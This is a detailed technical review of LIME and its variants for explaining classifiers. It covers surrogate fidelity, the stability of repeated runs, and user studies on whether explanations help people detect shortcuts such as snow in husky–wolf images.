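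A tree's output jumps at each split, so a tree surrogate needs many splits to approximate a gradual change and many leaves to represent a sum. If ten words each add a different fixed amount to the classifier's score, a linear surrogate needs ten weights, while an exact tree may need 1,024 leaves.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos try to soften the jumps with neural decision trees. Their method first fits an ordinary tree to the perturbed samples. It then converts the tree into a small neural network in which each split is a smooth curve instead of a jump, and adjusts all the splits together to bring the network closer to the classifier. They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets and measured R² on perturbed samples:

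| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

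The neural decision tree is the most faithful surrogate on seven of the eight datasets. The linear surrogate is the most faithful on Ames Housing and beats the ordinary tree on Diabetes, presumably because the network behaves almost linearly there. So a more flexible surrogate is not always more faithful, and it makes sense to try the linear one first. On Digits and Wine, no surrogate scored above 0.6.

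Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a neural decision tree stays interpretable because a reader can still trace a path from the root to a leaf, but the path is the whole explanation only when the splits are hard and one leaf determines the output. With soft splits, other leaves also contribute. At the setting they used, an input 0.5 above a threshold activates that split at less than half of its full strength, so the path only roughly describes what the surrogate computes. They also describe using the surrogate's gradient as the explanation, which again gives the reader a list of weights.

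The method was tested only on tabular data, with images and text left for future work. Smooth transitions between values would not help with words, which are either present or absent. Soft splits might still help with text, because a tree can approximate a sum more easily when several leaves contribute.

### Adding the interactions themselves

A more direct remedy is to keep the linear surrogate and add terms for the combinations that matter. The formula for "not good film" fits perfectly with just one extra term, for "not" and "good" together. The right combinations are hard to find because a text of 1,000 words has almost 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier software package for computing interactions can't handle more than about 20 features.

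*SPEX* (2025) presents a method for long inputs to large language models that, according to *ProxySPEX*, scales to about 1,000 features. The method assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and finds them with a sparse Fourier transform, without listing all the combinations. It chooses samples in patterns, each of which merges different coefficients into sums. For example, if "not" and "good" are always removed or kept together, their separate coefficients merge into one sum. When only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient, and comparing the sums across patterns shows which combination it belongs to.

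The method has less theory behind it than this description may suggest. The original 2014 algorithm failed on every problem that *SPEX* considers, so the paper modifies it heavily and leaves the theoretical analysis to future work.

Fourier coefficients are not easy to read either. The −0.15 for "not" and "good" is for features coded as +1 and −1, and few readers could say what it means for the review. The version with 0s and 1s is clearer: when both words are present, the score is 0.6 lower than their separate effects would suggest. According to *SPEX*, though, such AND terms can amplify small irregularities in the classifier's outputs. The AND term for five features adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so independent errors of 0.01 in each output give the term an error of about 0.06. Independent errors largely cancel in a Fourier coefficient because it is an average over all the outputs.

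One can fit the Fourier coefficients and then compute many common scores from them with simple formulas. For example, LIME's weight for a feature, without a kernel, is twice the coefficient of that single feature, which gives −0.40 for "not" and +0.10 for "good". An explanation could then show the usual weights first and the strongest interactions below them.

Whether a few terms are enough depends on the classifier. The detector that needs five superpixels has a single AND term but 32 Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude, and one that needs ten superpixels has 1,024. A person could describe the second detector in one sentence, but a method that looks for a few large coefficients would do poorly on it.

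For a single prediction, an analyst can often avoid the search by running the classifier on every combination of the six features with the largest weights, keeping everything else in place. This takes 64 runs, far fewer than LIME's usual 1,000 or 5,000. The result is an exact table of how those six features work together in this input, and most of the text or image stays intact. The table can't include a pair such as "not" and "bad" if the regression gave both words a weight of zero, so it helps to add any feature whose removal alone noticeably changes the output.

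## Why do repeated runs disagree, and what makes them agree?

Two analysts who run LIME on the same classifier and the same review can get different lists of words. If their settings are identical, the difference comes from chance, because each run draws its own perturbed samples. If one of them explained a slightly edited copy of the review, the edit may be responsible. If they chose different kernel widths or replacement values, their explanations describe different things and need not match. Drawing more samples reduces only the differences due to chance. Narrow and wide kernels still give "good" opposite signs in "not good film", however many samples are drawn.

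Tests have found that LIME is robust to sampling noise for some predictions but not for others. Before these tests, in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues had called it "fairly robust to sampling noise" because its kernel gives distant samples less weight.

### How much a weight varies from run to run

The size of the chance error follows from a standard formula for regression weights, which Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, apply to LIME. If the features are independent and all samples count equally, the variance of a weight is s² / (N × Var(z)). Here s is again the typical size of the surrogate's error on a sample (the residual standard deviation), and N is the number of samples. Var(z), the variance of the 0/1 feature, is ¼ for a fair coin, so the standard error is roughly

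2s / √N.

(The earlier formula, with N − d under the root, gives nearly the same result when there are many more samples than features.)

The value s measures the variation in the classifier's output that a sum of separate effects can't reproduce. It doesn't measure random error, because the classifier normally gives the same output for the same sample. If the classifier's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the surrogate has an R² of 0.75, then s = 0.20 × √0.25 = 0.10. If the classifier has no joint effects, s is zero, and any two runs with enough samples give the same weights.

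A small error in the weights can still change their order. Suppose s is 0.10 and two superpixels have true weights of 0.050 and 0.045:

| Samples per run | Standard error of each weight | Chance that two runs order the superpixels differently |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0126 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 0.0032 | 23% |
| 16,000 | 0.0016 | 2.5% |

These superpixels differ by only 0.005, which few readers would care about, but an explanation with room for only one of them will include the first in some runs and the second in others. If two features are exactly tied, as "superb" and "excellent" are, taking more samples never settles their order.

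Near-ties become more common as the number of features grows. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, neighbours in the ranking are about 0.01 apart with ten features and 0.001 apart with a hundred. With 1,000 samples, two runs order a pair of neighbours differently 23% of the time with ten features and almost half the time with a hundred. This fits the results on scanned documents, where rank agreement fell as the grid became finer.

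A narrow kernel has a similar effect, because it leaves fewer samples that count. If π is a sample's kernel weight, the samples are worth about

(Σπ)² / Σπ²

equally weighted ones. For 50 superpixels and 1,000 coin-flip samples, this is about 950 at the lime library's default width of 0.25, but only about 350 at a width of 0.1. If s stayed the same, the standard error would be about 65% larger. It may not stay the same, since a linear surrogate often fits better among near-copies of the input. The kernel can therefore reduce chance errors, as Ribeiro and colleagues expected, but only if s falls by enough to make up for the lost samples.

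Averaging the weights from ten runs of 1,000 samples gives about the same error as one run of 10,000, but the spread across the ten runs also shows the analyst how large the error is.

### Repeating the run

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and counted how often it selected each feature. One of their text classifiers, a naive Bayes model with 92% accuracy, separated newsgroup messages about electronics from messages about cryptography. For one message, all 100 runs selected the same three words: "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". When the task was to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, different runs could select different words. A single text is therefore a poor basis for judging LIME's stability.

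Zhang and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty: random sampling, the choice of settings, and differences between inputs in how credible the classifier looks. They illustrate the third with another message from the cryptography task, for which LIME selected mostly uninformative words. This may not be a fault in the explanation, since the classifier may have relied on those words.

Visani and colleagues propose two indices for comparing repeated runs, both from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs choose the same features. It is the percentage of features that two runs' lists share, averaged over all pairs of runs (45 pairs for ten runs). Random lists overlap too, so the score has to be compared with a baseline. In their example on Italian loan data (tabular), the classifier had 20 features and each explanation listed seven, so random lists would score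 about 35.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the weights between runs. Visani and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval around each weight, extending 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For each feature, they count the pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then average these counts over the features.

The CSI can be high even when the weights are imprecise. If the intervals are accurate and equally wide, two of them fail to overlap only when the weights differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, which happens by chance in about 0.6% of pairs. The index should then be around 99 even with very few samples, because the intervals get wider as the number of samples falls. It is low only when the weights vary more than the regression formula predicts. This can happen with a narrow kernel, because the formula treats a kernel weight as a measure of how precise a sample's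 output is, when it only measures how close the sample is to the input. The width of the intervals is a better guide to whether the weights are precise enough.

On the loan data, one choice of kernel width and penalty gave consistent explanations over ten runs, and another gave a different explanation each time. Both indices also work for text and images if the surrogate is a ridge regression. Calculating them took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so there is little reason to skip the check for a fast classifier.

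*OptiLIME* (2020) uses the two indices and R² to search for the kernel width that gives the most stable explanation while still describing the classifier locally. This replaces an arbitrary default width with one chosen by a stated criterion, but different reasonable criteria can still lead to different widths and explanations.

### Nearly identical inputs

Explanations of two inputs that hardly differ should hardly differ either, according to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They measure this by searching the neighbourhood of an input x for the x̃ that gives the largest value of

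‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖,

where e(x) is the list of weights for x and the bars stand for Euclidean length. The ratio is an estimate of a local Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the explanation can change as the input changes. A ratio of 5 means that the explanation moved five times as far as the input. No particular value is good or bad, so the measure serves mainly to compare methods.

In a small example with two features, LIME's explanations of a linear classifier were stable, while those of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In another test, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to a handwritten digit. The network's probability for the digit barely changed, but some explanations changed dramatically. Over 100 test digits, LIME was the most affected of the methods they compared, even though they searched for its worst case for only 40 steps,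 compared with 200 for the gradient-based methods.

However, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't mention fixing the random seed, so part of the change may come from new samples. If two runs on the same digit give explanations 0.02 apart, and the noisy copy is 0.01 away from the original, the ratio of these distances is around 2 even if the noise had no effect on the explanation. The noise may also have moved the borders of the superpixels, which would change the features. Running LIME repeatedly on the unchanged digit, and keeping the superpixels fixed for the noisy one, would separate these causes.

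Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the classifier isn't. If a classifier responds to background noise, an explanation meant for finding its faults should include that noise, even if it changes from one image to the next. They think someone who wants to understand the subject behind the predictions needs the stable features instead. LIME's usual purpose is closer to finding the classifier's faults.

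*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how much the explanations of two nearby inputs can differ under C-LIME, a variant for continuous inputs that perturbs them with Gaussian noise. The limit is the distance between the inputs multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, which is the classifier's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the size of the noise. Halving σ doubles the limit, because each explanation then covers a smaller neighbourhood and can change faster from point to point. The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to words, which can't change by a small amount.

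### Drawing more samples where they matter

The most direct remedy is to continue sampling until the ranking is clear. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, use a statistical test to decide how many samples that takes. The procedure follows the lasso path:

1. Draw an initial set of samples and find the two strongest candidates for the next place in the list.
2. Use the central limit theorem, by which averages of many samples vary in a predictable way, to estimate the chance that a new set of samples would reverse their order.
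3. If that chance is too high, draw more samples and test again.
4. Otherwise, add the stronger candidate and go on to the next place.

This procedure uses more samples where the choice is close and fewer where it isn't. On the simple estimate above, separating weights of 0.050 and 0.045 by two standard errors takes about 13,000 samples, and separating 0.050 from 0.049 takes about 320,000. An exact tie would never pass the test, so the procedure needs an upper limit on samples. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) note in *GLIME* that S-LIME gained stability but needed substantially more computing time. It may be better to report a close call as a tie than to draw a thousand more samples to decide it.

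### Adding prior knowledge

BayLIME, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the linear regression with a Bayesian one. The user specifies in advance what each weight is likely to be and how certain that is, for instance based on another explanation method. The reported weight combines this prior with the estimate from the samples, giving more influence to whichever is more certain.

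Suppose the prior for a word's weight has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and one run's estimate also has a standard error of 0.05. BayLIME returns the midpoint of the prior mean and the estimate. If two runs estimate 0.02 and 0.08, it returns 0.11 and 0.14, which halves the gap between them. But if the true weight is 0.05, both results are much too high. With ten times as many samples, the prior's share of the result falls from 50% to about 9%, so it adds less error but also does less to reduce the gap between runs.

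Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared BayLIME with other LIME variants on their eight tabular datasets, using their own implementation. They measured stability by the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, which is 1 when the weights keep the same proportions in every run. BayLIME averaged 0.937, lower than plain LIME's 0.994. To keep the comparison fair, they gave BayLIME an uninformative prior centred on zero, so the test leaves out the main reason for using the method, which is to add prior knowledge. The size of the difference is puzzling, since both methods fit a linear surrogate to samples drawn and weighted in the same way.

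### Removing the randomness

DLIME, by Zafar and Khan (2019), uses the classifier's training data instead of random samples. It groups similar training cases into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the input, and fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs for the cases in that cluster, so the same input always gets the same explanation. Visani and colleagues point out that the surrogate may approximate the classifier poorly where there are few training cases.

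In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's comparison, DLIME had a perfect stability of 1.000 on all eight datasets, but its R² ranged from 0.260 to 0.760. Its R² was higher than plain LIME's on four datasets and lower on the other four. Perfect agreement between runs also didn't guarantee similar explanations for similar inputs. DLIME scored below plain LIME on all eight datasets for what they call regularity, the cosine similarity between the explanations of an input and of its two nearest neighbours in the data. A likely reason is that two neighbours can fall into different clusters and so get explanations based on different cases.

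DLIME suits tables, where every case has the same features. The words of one review are features only for that review, and a training set is unlikely to contain copies of it with some words missing. For a text with few units, such as a prompt of eight sentences, an analyst can remove the randomness by running the classifier on all 256 combinations of kept and removed sentences. For longer texts, reusing the same masks, like fixing the seed, repeats one run's chance errors.

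### Building the kernel into the sampling

Tan and colleagues trace LIME's instability to the kernel, which Ribeiro and colleagues had credited for LIME's robustness. Their argument depends on using the Euclidean distance D between 0/1 vectors, with the kernel exp(−D²/σ²) and σ = 0.25. D² is then the number of missing superpixels, so a copy that lacks one gets a weight of e⁻¹⁶, about one nine-millionth, and a copy that lacks ten out of 20 gets about 10⁻⁷⁰.

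The lime library's default kernel also has a width of 0.25, but it uses cosine distance and gives a copy with half of its superpixels missing a weight of 0.50. Tan and colleagues state that they set the distance to Euclidean explicitly, as the 2016 paper recommends for images. Their argument therefore applies to users who change that setting, not to those who keep the default. (If their experiments kept the square root in the library's kernel, a copy that lacks one superpixel would count for 0.0003, which is still close to nothing.)

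With Euclidean distance, the perturbed samples together have so little influence compared with the ridge penalty of 1 that the superpixels' weights all come out close to zero. Their order then depends mostly on the few samples that happened to lose the fewest superpixels. Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18. They kept each photograph's superpixels fixed, ran LIME with ten random seeds, and compared the top 20 superpixels from each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. With more than 2,000 samples, LIME scored about 0.4. For a photograph with 40 superpixels, two random lists of 20 would score about 0.33.

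GLIME's remedy is to draw near-copies more often instead of giving them more weight. In the version called GLIME-Binomial, each superpixel stays with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)),

and all samples then count equally. With unlimited samples, this gives the same explanation as LIME with their kernel, but no sample goes to waste on a copy that hardly counts. Tan and colleagues also prove that far fewer samples are enough. Their bound for LIME contains the factor 2^(8d), where d is the number of superpixels, and their bound for GLIME-Binomial doesn't. But these are numbers of samples that suffice, not numbers that are necessary. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for LIME without a penalty has no such factor either, so the proof may exaggerate the difference.

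The published stability scores for GLIME-Binomial look impressive until one works out how many superpixels it removes. The second column below follows from the formula, and the scores are Jaccard indices for the top 20 superpixels:

| σ | Chance of removing a given superpixel | Score, 128 samples | Score, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 9 million | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 |
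| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 |

At σ = 0.25, 1,024 samples of a photograph with 50 superpixels have less than a 1% chance of containing even one removal. If the code follows the formula, the regression is fitted to 1,024 copies of the intact photograph, which contain no information about the effect of any region. All the weights are then equal, and the "top 20" depends on how the program breaks ties, which would be the same in every run. That would explain why the score is close to 1 at this setting and drops sharply at σ = 0.5, where the samples begin to differ from the original. Sampling near the input is still a sound idea, but the other rows are better evidence of what it achieves.

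Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions. With 1,024 samples, it scored between 0.91 and 0.92 for all four values of σ. It also needs no replacement value, a setting that can change the explanation. Tan and colleagues separately tested LIME with six replacement values, and two of them produced the same top superpixel less than 70% of the time, even with more than 2,000 samples. But GLIME-Gauss measures how the classifier responds to small changes in the pixels, so its weights don't show what would happen if a region were hidden.

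### Agreement across neighbourhoods

LINEX, which Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed in 2023, fits weights that hold across several neighbourhoods of the input. It tends to eliminate features whose effect changes direction from one neighbourhood to another, and to give conservative weights to the rest. This makes explanations of neighbouring inputs more similar.

A method that keeps only features with consistent effects might leave "good" out of its explanation of "not good film", because the direction of the word's effect depends on "not". The omission is reasonable if the reader wants features that always push the prediction in one direction, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the classifier treats this particular text.

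### Sampling in pairs at the decision boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, sample around the decision boundary instead of around the input. Their method builds its samples from adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes a classifier switch to another class:

1. Add a little random noise to the input to get a set of nearby points.
2. Attack each point until the predicted class changes. This gives a point just beyond the boundary.
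3. Attack that new point until the class changes back. This gives a second point, just on the original side.
4. Fit a logistic regression to all these pairs and use its weights as the explanation.

The two points in each pair lie close to the boundary on opposite sides, so the surrogate always has examples of both classes. Random samples around an input far from the boundary may all belong to one class, so many different lines fit them equally well.

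Khadka and colleagues tested three types of neural network on six tabular datasets, 18 cases in total. ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 cases. It was the most stable in 12, and they also report four ties for stability with the best of the other methods. The comparison somewhat favours ABLE because they tested it with four attacks, which gave it four chances to come first in each case. Some of these attacks need the classifier's gradients, so ABLE is not model-agnostic when it uses them.

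ABLE's weights show which features would change the verdict, and these can differ greatly from the features that affect the probability at the input. Text also has no single nearest part of the decision boundary. In the review with ten words of praise, the verdict becomes negative only after eight of them are deleted, and there are 45 ways to choose those eight. An attack that deletes words could end at any of the 45 resulting texts, so the choice of attack might bring back the variation that ABLE is meant to remove.

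### Stable explanations can be wrong

A program that gives the first word of every text a weight of 1 and all other words 0 is perfectly stable. Its VSI is 100, the cosine similarity between runs is 1, and small edits to the text don't change the weights. But its explanations contain no information about the classifier. A very strong ridge penalty makes explanations nearly as stable and uninformative, because it pushes every weight towards zero in every run. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that stable explanations may still be far from what the classifier does.

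Zhang and colleagues' artificial data (tabular) show a less obvious case. They divided the data into six groups, in each of which three of eight features determined the label, and trained a random forest on them. LIME kept picking up the features that separated the groups from each other, and for three of the groups these drowned out the features that mattered inside the group. When Zhang and colleagues drew the samples ten times closer to the input in one of those groups, LIME recovered the right three. More runs at the original distance would only have confirmed the wrong list. (The right answer here comes from the rule behind the data, which the forest may not have learned exactly.)

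They also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Over 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently chose the same five features, including race and age. Zhang and colleagues call these explanations trustworthy because they vary so little. The consistency rules out sampling noise, but it doesn't show that the forest relies on race as much as the weights suggest, let alone that COMPAS does.

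Bouyahia and Kalogeratos go further and argue that near-perfect stability is often a by-product of an inflexible surrogate. On this view, a straight line gives the same poor answer every time, while their neural decision tree varies more because it follows the classifier more closely. Their own results allow a test of this claim. The values below are averages over the eight datasets:

| Method | Surrogate | Stability | R² |
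|---|---|---|---|
| DLIME | Linear | 1.000 | 0.48 |
| GLIME | Linear | 0.994 | 0.66 |
| LIME | Linear | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| LIME with a tree | Ordinary decision tree | 0.990 | 0.60 |
| MPS-LIME | Linear | 0.958 | 0.53 |
| LIME with a neural tree | Neural decision tree | 0.955 | 0.75 |
| BayLIME | Linear | 0.937 | 0.60 |

The comparison between plain LIME and the neural tree supports them. The neural tree was more faithful than plain LIME on seven of the eight datasets but less stable on all eight, and its stability fell to 0.816 on Digits.

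The rest of the table fits the claim less well. DLIME has a perfect score because it does no random sampling, and it would have the same score with any surrogate fitted without randomness. The ordinary tree is more flexible than a straight line but almost as stable, with a stability of 0.999 and an R² of 0.890 on California Housing. Linear surrogates range in stability from 0.937 to 1.000, so inflexibility doesn't guarantee stability. GLIME, which is linear, beat the neural tree on both measures on Breast Cancer and Ames Housing. Evidently, the sampling matters at least as much as the surrogate.

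Cosine similarity also makes most of these methods look more alike than they are, because the largest weights dominate it. If one run gives three words weights of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.04 and the next gives them 0.50, 0.04 and 0.05, the similarity is 0.9996, but a two-word list would have a different second word in each run.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos see an advantage in the neural tree's variation between runs, since it can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. To benefit, a user has to run it several times and be able to tell which result is best, for example by comparing R² on fresh samples. A user who runs it once can't tell how far the explanation is from the others it could have produced.

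## Do the explanations help people find out what a classifier relies on?

A person can read a faithful explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion about the classifier. The 2016 recall test could not detect this because nobody had to interpret the lists of words. In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues report three experiments in which people used LIME's explanations to judge or repair a flawed classifier.

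### Newsgroup messages

Two of the experiments used newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. A classifier can sort these by clues that have nothing to do with religion. For example, the word "Posting" appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are about atheism. Such clues also work on the original test set, but not on texts from elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject and tested two classifiers of the same type on them, one trained on the original messages and the other on a copy from which they had removed many of the misleading features by hand.

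| Training data | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion, but no expertise in machine learning, had to choose which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. The worse one had scored higher on the original test set. The workers saw explanations of both classifiers side by side for six messages, with up to six words in each explanation. The explanations came either from LIME or from greedy, the word-by-word method from the recall test.

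The messages were either a random selection or the output of an algorithm called submodular pick, which looks for explanations that together cover the most important words. It computes the importance of word j as

Iⱼ = √( Σ |wᵢⱼ| ),

where wᵢⱼ is the word's weight in the explanation of message i and the sum runs over all messages. A set of messages scores the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its explanations. The algorithm repeatedly adds the message that raises this score most, so a second explanation containing "Posting" earns nothing extra for that word. This procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

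Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four settings, each of which had 100 people. They did better with LIME than with greedy, and much better with submodular pick than with random messages. No group chose without explanations, but that matters less here because the messages alone would have given workers little reason to prefer either classifier. The task was also fairly easy, since six random messages have about a 77% chance of including at least one with "Posting", and a worker only has to know that the word has nothing to do with atheism.

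In the second experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten-word explanations of ten predictions and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. They then repeated the process with five new people for each resulting classifier, which gave 50 classifiers after the second round and 250 after the third. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work.

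Accuracy on the web pages improved with both ways of choosing messages, but it improved more with submodular pick, which led workers to remove about 200 words, compared with 157 for random messages. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment because the workers didn't know about the web pages and so couldn't adapt their choices to them. However, the experiment had no group that marked words without seeing explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many misclassified newsgroup messages and still didn't notice the problems in the data. But a simple table of the words that occur almost only in one class would have exposed "Posting", and workers might have done just as well with that.

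### Huskies and wolves

The third experiment used the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow. They showed ten photographs with the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students, who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier was right about eight of the photographs, but it called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

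| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow mentioned it the second time, which is too many to attribute to chance. But the experiment can't show how many of them needed the explanations. All 27 students saw the photographs again, and being asked the same question twice suggests that the first answer missed something. Students could also find the answer from the photographs alone, as twelve had already done, because snow accounts for all ten predictions and the animal for only eight. A control group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have isolated the effect of the explanations.

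The evidence from the fall in trust has a similar weakness. The study had no sound classifier for comparison, so the students might have become more suspicious of any classifier after seeing its predictions explained by patches of an image.

All three experiments also used shortcuts that suit LIME. "Posting" is a word and snow fills whole superpixels, so LIME can give each its own weight. A classifier that relied on an image's sepia tone would have been a much harder test.

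### Comparing people with and without explanations

Four later studies measured what explanations add beyond the inputs and predictions: *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). Only the first two, which used text, included LIME.

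| Study | Data | Explanations | LIME tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Film reviews; a table of personal data | LIME, Anchors and three others | Yes |
| Arora and colleagues | Hotel reviews | LIME, integrated gradients, weights of linear models | Yes |
| Colin and colleagues | Photographs | Six kinds of heat map | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Photographs of dogs | A heat map and two other kinds | No |

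Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates to predict a classifier's output, first without explanations and then with them. In one version, students studied 16 examples and then predicted the output for new inputs. The classifier was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't do well by guessing the true label. In the other version, they saw an input with its prediction and then predicted the output for an altered copy. The output changed for half of the copies, so assuming that it would stay the same wouldn't work well either. The table combines both versions, and its second column is an average over the students for all five methods.

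| Data | Accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Personal data (tabular) | 70.7% | +11.3 | +2.4 to +20.1 |

LIME clearly helped only on the tabular data. For text, the interval is wide enough to include a gain of ten points, so it is unclear whether LIME helped. The tabular result isn't certain either. Testing five methods on two kinds of data gave ten comparisons, and if no method had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 13%.

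Like the husky experiment, this one had no separate control group. Colin and colleagues object that people may improve simply because the round with explanations always comes second. But practice probably didn't contribute much, since two of the other methods raised accuracy on the same tabular data by less than two points.

One film review suggests why a list of weights may not help. The classifier judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". LIME listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04 and an intercept of 0.91, so a reader would expect the review to stay positive. The weights describe the effect of removing words from the original review, so they don't show the effect of adding a new word such as "devoid".

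The students nevertheless gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods on text, 4.78 out of 7, for showing why the classifier "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions by the students. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), which studies another type of text classifier, rates LIME best at justifying predictions with relevant evidence, but reports that no method was impressive at revealing how a model behaves.

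Arora and colleagues gave people a more active task. Participants guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the opinion it expressed. They could watch the classifier's output change as they typed. Some groups also saw highlighted words in the training rounds, but a control group did not, and no group saw highlights in the test rounds.

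None of the explanations clearly improved the guesses. For a classifier based on BERT, LIME and integrated gradients didn't improve the edits either. But people did lower BERT's confidence significantly more after seeing the word weights of a single linear model that imitated BERT on all reviews. The task was therefore possible, and people learned something from a summary of the whole classifier that they did not learn from explanations of single reviews. Submodular pick similarly tries to cover a classifier's important words with a few examples. The control group was also unusually strong, because trying out edits is a good way to learn what a classifier responds to.

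### The husky test with a control group

Colin and colleagues repeated the husky and wolf task with about 30 people in each group. One group saw only photographs and predictions during training. Another saw maps that highlight whatever stands out in a photograph but contain no information about the classifier. Six more groups saw real explanations. Everyone then predicted the classifier's output for new photographs without any explanation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the classifier was wrong on half of these, so recognising the animal didn't help people predict the output.

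After three training sessions, people without explanations were right 62.9% of the time, and people with the uninformative maps were right 61.4% of the time. Accuracy was 78.1% with occlusion, the method closest to LIME because it covers parts of the image, and 84.1% with Grad-CAM, which highlights broad areas using the network's internal signals. These results support the main conclusion of the 2016 experiment much better than the original numbers do. Highlighting regions can help people discover that a classifier uses the background, and the benefit doesn't come merely from seeing something highlighted in the photographs.

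The benefit depended on the task. None of the six methods noticeably helped people predict a network's mistakes on ImageNet photographs. A classifier that relies on snow applies a single rule to every photograph, while a general image classifier may fail for many different reasons. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that heat maps helped people predict a network's output, but only to an accuracy of 60.7%.

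### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations reveal a shortcut to people who don't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and confirmed the flaw by adding the shortcut to other images. A classifier counted as flawed if adding the shortcut switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class associated with it, and as sound if it never switched more than 10%.

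They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts. The explanations were SmoothGrad, a heat map based on gradients; TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images; and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives median answers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

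| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the flawed classifier, and only with a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective against unknown shortcuts, which is slightly too strong for SmoothGrad and TCAV. Both lowered the flawed classifier's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound one's at 4, so some people apparently noticed something, although a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the classifier.

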